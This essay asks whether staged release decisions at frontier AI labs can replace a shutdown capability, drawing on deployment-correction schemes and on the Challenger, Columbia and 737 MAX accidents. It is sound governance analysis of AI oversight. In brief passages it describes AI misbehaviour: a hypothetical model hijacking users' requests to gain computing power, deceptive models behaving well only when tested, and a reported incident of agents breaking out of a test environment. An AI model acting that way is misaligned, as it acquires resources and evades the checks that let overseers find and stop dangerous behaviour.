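# Can stepwise release decisions replace a shutdown capability in frontier AI labs?

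## What a shutdown capability does and what release decisions do

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They limit the danger from these models by deciding, step by step, who may use each one and for what, and by keeping some means of switching it off once it is in use. Access decisions are routine, but switching off a model that millions of people rely on is rare and expensive, so a lab has reason to hope that enough careful access decisions will make a shutdown unnecessary. However, many small decisions, each reasonable at the time, may use up the safety margin, which is the distance between how people run a system and the point at which it fails.

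### How a frontier model runs

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are the strengths of the connections in a network. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the network's output is useful. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Using the model afterwards, which is called inference, takes much less computing power. A server loads the weights, takes in a user's text and computes a reply. A popular model runs as many copies at once, on servers that belong to the lab or to a cloud company, so switching the model off means dealing with both the file and every running copy.

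Most users never have the model file. They type into a chat application, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), a channel that carries text to the lab's servers and brings replies back. The lab puts account checks, usage limits and filters along that channel. Bengio and colleagues call the model and everything around it a system, to distinguish it from the model alone. GPT-5, for example, is a model that has run inside the ChatGPT system. Because the lab controls the channel, it can close an account, refuse a class of requests or stop answering altogether, and the user has no copy of the model to run instead.

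Some developers publish their models' weights, which is the clearest existing case of a release decision with no shutdown capability behind it. Anyone can download the weights, run them on private machines and train the safeguards out. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take copies down, which hinders casual misusers, but a determined person who has kept a copy can post it again elsewhere. The developer would have just as little control over stolen weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The developer gives up the power to gate access, monitor use and roll the release back. To leave a wider safety margin, the framework recommends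 testing more conservatively before release, with alarms that go off at lower levels of dangerous ability.

Labs also use new models before any outsider has access. Staff test them, do research with them and have them write code, sometimes for months, and some models are never released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the expectation that companies will first use their most advanced systems internally, and finds that governance of this use is largely missing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal use comes before release and affects it. A lab that uses its best model for AI research is already shaping what it will release next year, and no outside observer can examine that choice. Release decisions differ from a shutdown capability here because holding back a release leaves the internal copies running.

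### Release in stages, in 2019 and now

A shutdown capability is the technical means and the authority to halt a model quickly in all its uses. It is popularly called a "kill switch", which suggests a button. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, objects to that image and treats stopping as an institutional practice in which somebody must decide what can be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. In this sense, a lab lacks a shutdown capability if nobody has the right to use its off-command, even if the command works perfectly.

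A release decision is any choice to widen, narrow or keep the access that people or programs have to a model, inside or outside the lab. Examples include opening a model to the public, raising a customer's hourly request limit, giving the model a web browser and leaving existing permissions unchanged. Many of these decisions depend on a capability gate, a rule that withholds the model or one of its abilities until the model passes a test, a safeguard is in place or the lab has vetted the user.

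"Staged release" is the best-known way of making these decisions in sequence, and the phrase has changed its meaning. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes in 2019. OpenAI published the smallest, with 124 million parameters (roughly, weights), in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It feared that the larger versions would produce more convincing fake news and spam. Over those nine months it watched public forums for signs of misuse, worked with four outside research institutions, and used what it learned from the smaller versions to decide about releasing the larger ones. It found minimal evidence of misuse.

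Each of those steps permanently released a different, stronger model. If OpenAI had discovered serious misuse in June, it could have withheld the two largest versions but could not have recalled the 355-million-parameter model. Withholding the larger versions would also have worked only for a limited time, because students at two universities had meanwhile replicated GPT-2, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated actors could do so whatever OpenAI chose.

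OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and GPT-4 private and gave customers access through an API, which *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) classes as "structured access". "Staged release" now mostly means giving the same model to successively larger groups. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the European Union's Code of Practice lists this as an example of a safety mitigation: API access for vetted users at first, gradual expansion based on monitoring, and no public download of the weights initially.

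In the newer form of staged release, through an API, the lab keeps the weights, so it can reverse a step. If the first thousand users reveal a danger, the lab can cut off their access while it looks for a fix. Monitoring between steps is useful mainly because the lab can act on what it finds. Much of the safety of a staged API release therefore depends on the ability to cut off access, and arguing that staging makes this ability unnecessary risks counting the same protection twice.

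The old and new meanings overlap when a developer plans to eventually publish a model's weights. The *Standards Profile* recommends a hosted period first, long enough for serious problems to show. That works only if the weights stay private during that period. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*).

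### From blocking one user to powering off

Labs can restrict a model that is already in use, to varying degrees. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts these restrictions into five kinds, in a scheme based on incident response in computer security. The scheme covers only models whose developer, or another upstream party, still controls access.

| Kind of correction | What the lab does | Who still has the model afterwards |
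|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks people or groups, or admits only those on an approved list | Everyone the lab has not shut out |
| Limits on frequency | Caps prompts, outputs, the number of users or the number of applications | Most users, at a lower rate |
| Limits on features | Filters outputs, shortens the text the model can take in at once, withdraws custom training, restricts autonomous action | Everyone, with some abilities missing |
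| Limits on uses | Forbids high-stakes applications, offers a narrower version, cuts off tools such as web browsing | Everyone, for fewer purposes |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model from the market, powers off the servers, destroys the model, or bars its return until an independent review | Nobody outside the lab after a withdrawal; nobody at all once every copy is off |

O'Brien and colleagues call this a toolbox and expect labs to mix the tools. Their advice on when to use each tool forms a ladder, with a low threshold for mild responses such as filtering outputs and a high one for shutdown. A proposed US law, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a similar gradation. It would require frontier companies to maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut down an advanced model in an emergency, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its two sponsors.

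A ladder of this kind blurs the line between release decisions and a shutdown capability. A deployment correction is a release decision that narrows access, and pulling a model from the market is a decision to give no customers access. If "stepwise release decisions" included market removal, they could trivially replace a shutdown capability because they would already contain one. The question is therefore whether the lower rungs, together with the gates that come before release, can replace the top rung. The top rung also varies in extent. Market removal falls short of halting all uses of a model, because it leaves the weights in place and the lab's own staff still using them.

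Two hypothetical cases from the same paper show when partial restrictions are enough and when they are not. In the first, a lab raises its hourly limit on prompts after a long safe period. Programs that chain the model's answers into long autonomous tasks used to stall a few minutes into every hour. Now they run without a break, and somebody uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The lab restores the old limit, with exceptions for customers such as emergency services, and this is enough for the time being. In the second case, another company's powerful model has leaked, and people use it to write attacks that defeat a lab's filters faster than the lab can patch them. The lab considers limiting access to approved customers, but attackers could break into those accounts, so it withdraws its own model from everyone.

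### What a substitute would have to supply

To replace a lab's shutdown capability, release decisions would have to take effect quickly, cover every copy and use of the model, give someone the authority to act without consensus, be independent of the judgements that approved the model, and stop harm already under way. A shutdown capability is meant to do all of this, though no existing one is certain to.

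Speed is needed because software can do a great deal of damage before people can meet to discuss it. In 2012, a fault in a trading program cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues cite this case when they recommend rapid intervention of the kind built into stock exchanges and nuclear plants. A release decision works better than a shutdown against the danger it was designed for, because it withholds access from the start. But it can't provide a quick response to a danger that nobody noticed until after release, because the next decision comes with the next proposal to widen access, which may be weeks away.

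Coverage depends partly on how many copies of the model exist. A business partner may hold the weights, a cloud company may host them, and other firms' products may call the model thousands of times a minute. Perez points out that stopping an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as browsers and code) at one site can leave the activity running at another, and there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) is more optimistic about the engineering, provided the systems have stayed inside data centres. A gate can help keep them there. A lab that strictly limits who receives weights and which tools a model may use has fewer places to reach when something goes wrong. But a gate on public release doesn't cover internal use. A lab would also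 have to gate its own staff's access, and would still need some way to stop internal jobs that are already running.

The case for letting one person order a shutdown without consensus comes from factories. Toyota gave every worker on its production line an Andon cord, which could halt the line. O'Brien and colleagues imagine someone using similar authority at an AI lab at five in the morning. A model has been hijacking other users' requests to get itself more computing power. An automatic limit has already cut off all but a short list of essential customers, but those customers are still getting strange replies. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the night team consults the playbook and orders a full emergency shutdown without asking anyone.

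Release gates can provide this kind of authority, and may do so better than shutdown switches. If release requires every reviewer's signature, any one reviewer can block it. After release, however, the model keeps running if the reviewers disagree. A lab could fix this by granting permissions that expire unless every reviewer renews them, so that those who want to continue would again need everyone's agreement. But the lab would need a way to cut off outside users when a permission expired, which amounts to a shutdown switch for those users, triggered by a timer.

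Whether a model accepts shutdown is a separate question from whether a lab can order it.

Independence from other safeguards is harder to achieve for both a shutdown capability and release decisions. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes the B-52 that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of them had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless, and only a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness.

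A series of release gates can have the same fault. If the same team applies the same tests at every stage, a dangerous ability that the tests cannot detect will pass the fifth gate as easily as the first. Gates can in principle meet this requirement if different people run different tests at each one, though this takes extra resources. A switch doesn't automatically meet it either. If the executives who approved the release also decide whether an alarm is genuine, or if the alarm depends on a monitor that misses the same things as the tests, the switch fails along with the gate. Perez writes that the regulated firm largely judges for itself the evidence that would justify stopping an AI agent, and that the system could corrupt that evidence.

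Stopping harm already under way is the requirement that no release gate can meet, because refusing the next group of users does not affect what current users are doing. A shutdown meets it only in part, because it ends only the model's further contribution. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who has already obtained the design of a dangerous pathogen and shared it. They say that containment of that incident has failed and that restrictions can only prevent the next one. A shutdown may stop nearly all the remaining harm if an agent is in the middle of an intrusion, but it does very little about a document already in circulation.

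Stepwise release decisions are still worthwhile because they can make shutdowns rarer, but they don't replace the capability. If they stop nine of every ten dangerous releases, the lab still needs a way to shut down the tenth. O'Brien and colleagues consider prevention the best cure, but they give two reasons why some dangers will get through. The first is that tests before release miss things, because the range of possible uses is too broad, some hazards appear only when a model interacts with other systems, and a deceptive model might behave well during testing. The second is that a released model can become more dangerous without any new training, when users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools, so a release decision that was right at the time can be wrong three months later. O'Brien and colleagues also worry about the opposite substitution, in which labs under competitive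 pressure play down risks to release sooner and rely on later corrections to catch what they let through.

### One dangerous ability, found at three moments

Suppose a lab's new model can find and exploit flaws in the software that controls water treatment plants. The lab keeps the model's weights on its own servers.

If testers discover the ability before release, the lab withholds the model and launches later. There is then no public deployment to shut down. However, several hundred engineers inside the lab may already be running the model in coding tools with network access. Withholding the model from the public does not stop those jobs, so the lab must also restrict or stop them.

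Now suppose the discovery comes after release to 1,000 vetted users. The lab has their names, their contracts and a record of their requests. It can revoke their access keys in minutes and then check the logs to see who asked about water plants. Staged release works best in a case like this, where the group is small, the records are good and stopping access causes little disruption. But revoking access is what protects the water plants. A decision not to admit the next 10,000 users would leave the ability with the people who already have it.

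The small group also limits what the lab can learn by waiting for misuse. If one person in 1,000 would misuse the model, the chance that a random group of 1,000 contains no such person is about 37 per cent. If the rate is one in 100,000, the chance is 99 per cent, but 100 million users would include about 1,000 misusers. Vetting lowers the rate in the first group, so seeing no misuse there is even weaker evidence about the public. The lab can learn much more from vetted users who deliberately try to break the model than from vetted users who only use it as intended.

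After release to everyone, the lab can still stop answering requests, and this may be technically no harder than before. But it would disrupt more people, because other companies have built products on the model, and their customers may not even know that it is there. O'Brien and colleagues recall that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before either had many dependents, and they fear that companies will be less willing to pull models that many products depend on. So the lab will probably start by filtering requests about industrial control software, which is sensible if the danger is narrow and the filter holds. If attackers get round the filter faster than the lab can repair it, the remaining option is to withdraw the model, and attacks that users have already written will still work until the water plants patch their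 software. Had the lab published the weights, none of the options in the table above would work on copies already downloaded, and the lab could do little more than warn the plants.

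## Accident investigations: how small decisions used up safety margins

Outsiders rarely see the memos, minutes and waivers through which an organisation approved a danger one step at a time, but accident investigators can read them. Some of the fullest records concern the space shuttles Challenger, which broke up in 1986, and Columbia, which broke up in 2003, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019. A shuttle launch resembles a release decision with no shutdown capability, because NASA reviewed each launch at several levels but nobody could switch off the solid-fuel boosters after ignition.

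### Challenger's O-rings

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup for the first. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Rogers Commission's official investigation, *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), traces the problem to 1977, when a pressure test showed that the joint bent open under load instead of squeezing shut. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable. His branch then wrote two stronger memos, and the Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol doubted that the test showed a serious problem, and the shuttle began flying in 1981 with much the same joint.

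| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | The first erosion of a primary O-ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep | Left it out of the next flight's readiness review |
| 1982 | The second ring might not seal once the joint had opened | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | Calculated that the worst possible erosion was tolerable, and kept flying |
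| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, soot got past primary rings and heat reached a secondary ring | Judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| June 1985 | After an April flight, a primary ring that had never sealed and a partly eroded secondary ring | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| December 1985 to January 1986 | More damage, with no repair ready | Marked the problem closed five days before Challenger's last launch, by mistake according to the project's managers |

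In 1984 NASA and Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory, so they had a safety margin of 0.005 inches. Later tests showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing. However, the ring that engineers examined in June 1985 had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, because the calculation assumed that the ring would seal and this one never did. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, argued to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, that if the analysis had failed for that joint, it was suspect for the others too. Mulloy answered that the pre-flight leak test had been too weak to expose a bad seal, and that NASA had since raised the test pressure.

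The stronger test itself caused damage. Technicians checked the seal by blowing air between the rings, which could punch holes in the protective putty and let hot gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 to 88 per cent. Both organisations knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure to be sure that the joint passed its test.

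NASA placed stricter restrictions on the joint as the danger grew, but they did not help because NASA also waived them. In December 1982 Marshall moved the joint into Criticality 1, which the Rogers Commission describes as the category for parts whose failure could by itself destroy the vehicle. Such parts could fly only with a waiver, and NASA signed the joint's waiver less than a week before the next launch. The launch constraint of July 1985 was supposed to hold flights until engineers had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur, but Mulloy had the authority both to impose it and to waive it. The Rogers Commission found that Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, who headed the top two levels of the launch review, knew of neither the constraint nor its six waivers.

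On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff O-rings would seal too slowly, and the company recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53 degrees, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by this advice but would not launch against it, so Thiokol had the power to stop the flight. Its managers asked for a five-minute break to confer, which lasted thirty minutes. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers.

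Lund testified that in earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening Lund and the others found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for delay, had seen far more soot behind the rings after the coldest launch than after a warm one, but he couldn't quantify the danger.

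Better evidence was available in the files, but the managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, which showed no pattern between 53 and 75 degrees. The Commission later added the undamaged flights. Rings had been damaged on all four launches at 63 degrees or colder, but on only three of the twenty at 66 degrees or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold launches being among the seven with damage would have been about one in 300. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

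### Normalization of deviance and other kinds of drift

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) called this process the normalization of deviance. A group comes to treat a departure from its own safety standard as acceptable because no disaster followed. *System Effects*, her later essay that also covers Columbia, explains how this can happen among competent people who want to be safe.

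Safety margins begin to shrink when engineers see something that the design forbids, such as a burnt O-ring, investigate it, conclude that the system can tolerate it, and fly again. They treat the crew's safe return as evidence for the decision, and compare the next burnt ring with the last one instead of with the original design. Warnings are easy to misread during this process. A few clean flights after a damaged one suggest that a fix has worked. Damage in freak conditions, such as record cold in Florida, seems unlikely to recur. By the time damage turns up on most flights, it looks normal. In an interview for Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan said that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

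Vaughan also blames a "culture of production". NASA needed to keep to its schedule to secure its yearly funding from Congress, so it delayed flights for clear threats but kept flying with ambiguous ones. The managers who might have intervened were affected by what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which dividing an organisation into specialised groups and levels hides the seriousness of a problem from the people who oversee the whole, even if nobody conceals anything. After the cold launch of January 1985, an 18-page briefing at Marshall listed low temperature as a factor. The top-level review received a one-page chart that described the risk as acceptable and left out temperature, so managers reading it had no particular reason to ask for the full briefing.

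The most disputed part of Vaughan's account is the claim that people followed the rules, and that the reviews and signatures reassured NASA's staff that they had done everything possible for safety. The Commission's record only partly supports this. NASA did hold the reviews and sign the waivers, but its rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level up, and Marshall didn't. When the Commission asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why he had proposed closing a problem that nobody had solved, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, records that the Commission blamed ineffective communication and management there, and that journalists and academics mostly repeated this reading. Enforcing the reporting rules might have saved the crew if the Commission was right, but if Vaughan was right, another set of reviewers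 would have received the same one-page chart. The evidence suggests that NASA needed both better enforcement and a reviewer who could look at the raw data.

In another theory of drift, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured an organisation's way of working as a point inside three boundaries. Crossing them leads to bankruptcy, a workload staff cannot cope with, or accidents. Pressure to save money and effort moves the point away from the first two boundaries and therefore towards the third. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) reproduces the diagram, captioned with the prediction that behaviour "will very likely migrate toward the boundary". In this account, drift doesn't require anyone to see an anomaly and explain it away. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, which shows that the theory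 is coherent but not that real organisations behave this way.

Scott Snook's term "practical drift" comes from a study of how two US fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. Each unit had adapted the written procedures to its own daily work, which was harmless until the units had to act together and each assumed that the others were still following them. Unlike Vaughan's engineers, who drifted largely by following procedure, Snook's units drifted away from it. Sidney Dekker's "drift into failure", the broadest of these ideas, describes how scarcity and competition push a whole system towards the edge of safe operation, with each small adaptation making the next easier to justify.

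An AI lab might have one kind of drift without the others. With normalization of deviance, it would have a growing list of accepted exceptions to tests that models once had to pass before release. Rasmussen's migration could happen without any exceptions, if the lab tested each new model for one day less than the last. In practical drift, the safety team might believe that engineers run an unreleased model only in a sealed environment, months after they stopped doing so. An auditor who checked only the list of exceptions would miss both migration and practical drift.

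### Columbia and the return of the pattern

NASA's design rules also forbade the shuttle's external fuel tank to shed debris, but pieces of its insulating foam broke off on most flights and chipped the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. In January 2003, a large piece hit Columbia's wing about 82 seconds after launch. The orbiter broke up on re-entry, killing all seven crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) finds that NASA made the same series of decisions about the foam as it had about the O-rings. Its engineers concluded after the first incidents that the design could tolerate the damage, and NASA then treated each later strike that did no serious harm as evidence that flying was safe. The Board compared the engineers' "experience base" to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold larger and larger departures from the design.

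In October 2002, three months before Columbia's launch, a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank damaged a booster. It was the first known loss from that spot in ten years. Managers gave it a lower status than earlier cases and twice postponed the deadline for corrective action, the second time until after Columbia's flight.

NASA's managers again reversed the burden of proof. After the strike, engineers asked for military photographs of the orbiter in space. Managers cancelled the first request because it had not gone through proper channels, and told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures, though the engineers could not show how serious the need was without them.

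By then NASA had responded to Challenger by centralising control of the shuttle, tightening its tracking of anomalies and setting up a headquarters safety office. But the safety offices at its centres still got their money from the programmes they checked, according to Vaughan, and later budget cuts reduced their staff again. The cuts looked reasonable because the shuttle had flown 87 missions in 17 years without a major accident. The Board also criticised the launch review, in which every responsible party signed, and concluded that a process built on consensus in effect made no one accountable.

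According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter in which the Board compares the two accidents, so this apparently strong confirmation of her theory isn't an independent test. The slipped deadline and the cancelled photographs are facts regardless of who described them, but an author with another theory might have given more weight to the differences between the accidents. The Board itself noted several, including that it found no trail of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one Thiokol's engineers left. The Challenger dispute took a few hours among 34 people before the launch, when a delay would have prevented the accident, while the Columbia dispute went on for days in scattered groups, with the crew already in orbit.

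The Board's chapter also contains evidence that schedule pressure had not completely disabled NASA's gates. NASA halted launches, sometimes for months, when engineers found faulty wiring, or cracks in a part whose failure could obviously destroy the vehicle. The gates failed for dangers that NASA had already classified as tolerable, and by the time foam hit Columbia's wing, more than twenty years of flights seemed to support that classification.

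### The 737 MAX: many approvals and one grounding

According to Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Boeing modified its existing 737 to compete with a more efficient airliner Airbus had announced, because a new design would take longer and cost more. Boeing could then certify the modified plane, the 737 MAX, as a variant of the old aircraft, which spared airlines expensive simulator training for their pilots. However, the MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down in certain conditions.

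MCAS started as a minor system for rare situations in which the plane's nose pitched up steeply. During development, Boeing let it act in more situations, let it move the tail surface about four times as far, and made it rely on a single sensor. Boeing assessed each change as acceptable. Boeing employees acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did much of the safety analysis, which the agency nominally oversaw. Some FAA engineers raised concerns and were overruled by their managers.

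The MCAS case differs from the shuttle cases, though Barkett and colleagues treat it as normalization of deviance. Before the first crash, MCAS had no long history of alarming incidents in service that Boeing could have learned to tolerate. The danger built up during design, as Boeing turned a small component into a powerful one that still depended on a sensor that could fail. A lab could make the same mistake if it gave a model a web browser, then a tool for running code, then permission to work unattended overnight, and compared each new configuration only with the previous one.

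In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading led MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, to force down a Lion Air flight off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA issued instructions for pilots and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. That December, an internal FAA assessment estimated that the flaw, if left uncorrected, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. NASA had similarly kept flying the shuttle while engineers worked on a repair for the O-rings. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, European regulators the day after that, and the FAA a day later.

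The grounding took every MAX out of passenger service within days, even though the aircraft was certified. Refusing to certify the next change would have left several hundred aircraft flying. The grounding also put the burden of proof back on Boeing, which had to show that the fleet was safe before it could return to service. This took 20 months in the United States, and regulators used the time to examine MCAS as a whole. The revised version compares two sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly, and pilots must train for it in a simulator. In principle, the FAA could have demanded all of this before certification, but it had given many small approvals over several years, and no single one required it to.

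The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX in November 2018 but chose not to, so its power to do so did not protect the people on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The agency had approved the aircraft and was among the last to ground it, after regulators that had relied on its certificate had already done so. This is a reason for an AI lab to give shutdown authority to someone who did not sign off on the release.

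### Organisations where junior staff can stop the work

Some organisations that run dangerous technologies don't seem to drift towards an accident as the ones in these cases did. In the 1980s a group of researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, looked for such organisations. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and US Navy aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations because they had very few serious accidents for the amount of hazardous work they did. Even the most junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck can stop a landing if they see a hazard. In an often-told example, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day the commander commended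 the sailor.

At Thiokol, by contrast, Boisjoly could object, but only the managers could stop the launch, and they had come to think that stopping required proof. The sailor needed no proof that the tool was near an engine. NASA's reviews did give every responsible party some authority, since each had to sign and could in theory have refused. But a reviewer who has seen only a one-page summary is unlikely to refuse, and one who must first prove the danger may be unable to. A veto over release therefore protects a lab much less than it appears to, unless the reviewer can see the raw test results and refuse to sign on suspicion alone.

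Most stops on a carrier also cause little disruption, an advantage that NASA and Boeing lacked. A pilot who has to abandon a landing can usually circle and try again. The carrier evidence therefore applies best to a lab's smaller corrections, such as pausing an agent or lowering a usage limit for an hour. It is weaker support for the idea that junior staff would shut down a product with millions of users, or that their managers would approve. Even so, the Columbia Board thought the approach could help NASA, and Vaughan reports that the board recommended training managers to work across ranks in a crisis instead of sticking to protocol.

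The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any organisation could avoid serious accidents for long if its technology was both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads to others faster than people can step in. He developed this theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), partly from the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve there stuck open, and confusing instrument readings led the operators to misjudge what was happening in the reactor. Perrow argued that complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and that an organisation can't have both. The Berkeley researchers replied that aircraft carriers manage both by following a strict hierarchy in routine periods and deferring to whoever knows most when the pace picks up. Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity,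 as NASA's leak test did. A false alarm could likewise trigger a lab's automatic shutdown and cut off a hospital that uses its model.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two schools against the record of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). None of the weapons had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to support the high-reliability school. But Sagan found a long series of close calls, which military commands had reasons to play down instead of learning from. A clean record may therefore reflect luck, and some of the organisations that the Berkeley group admired may not have had their accident yet. This means we can't infer from an organisation's good record that letting junior staff stop the work produced it, though Sagan's criticism isn't evidence against the practice itself.

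### Whether AI labs share the pattern

Barkett and colleagues argue from four premises that frontier AI labs are already subject to the dynamics that preceded Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes.

1. Four mechanisms lay behind those disasters. Production pressure shifted the burden of proof onto people who urged caution, staff took past success as evidence of safety, structural secrecy kept warnings from those who could act on them, and outside oversight lost its independence.
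2. All four are visible in frontier labs. The labs race one another and treat uneventful releases as proof that their tests work. Their safety researchers may lack the authority to change a launch, and the labs write, run and enforce their own safety frameworks, the policies that state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.
3. The labs are in a worse position than NASA or Boeing were. They are young organisations with all four mechanisms operating at once, and they understand their systems less well.
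4. The mechanisms operate through safety procedures, so completing every procedure is not much protection.

They conclude that labs are prone to drift towards failure even if everyone in them acts in good faith. The last premise has the best support. NASA's reviews approved the O-rings flight after flight, and Boeing assessed each expansion of MCAS.

The claim about past disasters is weaker, because Barkett and colleagues selected only disasters as cases. They acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms operate, not how often they end in failure, but a prediction about AI labs depends on that frequency. They also cite as support a review of 33 studies in the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries, which found these dynamics in every sector. But mechanisms this widespread may do little to distinguish organisations that fail from those that don't. Suppose that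 10 of 1,000 hazardous organisations have a disaster in some decade, and that all 10 had the four mechanisms, as did 900 of the other 990. Finding the mechanisms in an organisation would then raise its estimated chance of disaster from 1 per cent to only about 1.1 per cent. The real proportions are unknown, and nobody can work them out from a list of disasters.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared NASA's launches with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette. The Columbia Board objected that someone playing Russian roulette knows the gun may be loaded, whereas NASA's engineers judged one ambiguous incident at a time and believed they understood it. Every Criticality 1 part on the shuttle needed a waiver to fly, and almost none of those parts ever caused an accident, so the O-ring waiver did not stand out in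 1983. Vaughan adds that people looking back after an accident tend to miss the mistakes that safety reforms prevented. The same caution applies to judging a lab's past decisions after something has gone wrong. But it doesn't excuse the O-ring decisions of 1985, because engineers were already warning in writing that a flight could be lost.

Most of what labs do can't yet be judged in hindsight, so the evidence that the mechanisms operate there is indirect. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned and said that products had taken priority, and to OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke out of a test environment. They concede that this evidence is also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two explanations, they propose checking whether labs change their safety frameworks after new findings about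 danger or after moves by competitors. Experiments on how people judge near misses offer another check, at least on the tendency to treat a lucky escape as a success.

Parts of the comparison fit labs poorly. The FAA had decades of independence to lose, but no comparable regulator ever supervised frontier AI, so oversight of labs is better described as missing than as eroded. NASA's designers had ruled out any erosion of the O-rings, so investigators could later measure the drift against a fixed standard, but labs write their standards as they go. A lab that loosens a test may be drifting, or it may have learned that the test was too strict, and an outsider often can't tell which.

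Other differences favour the labs. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that lab staff discuss these risks far more openly than NASA's did, but doubt that awareness is enough while the incentives stay the same. A lab can also run a model through a million test conversations before releasing it, while NASA had only 24 shuttle flights to learn from before Challenger. Such testing helps to find faults that appear in ordinary conversation, but it helps much less if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A lab that hosts its own model can also withdraw it after release. Its position is therefore closer to that of the FAA in November 2018, when the agency could still have grounded the 737 MAX, than to that of NASA after ignition.

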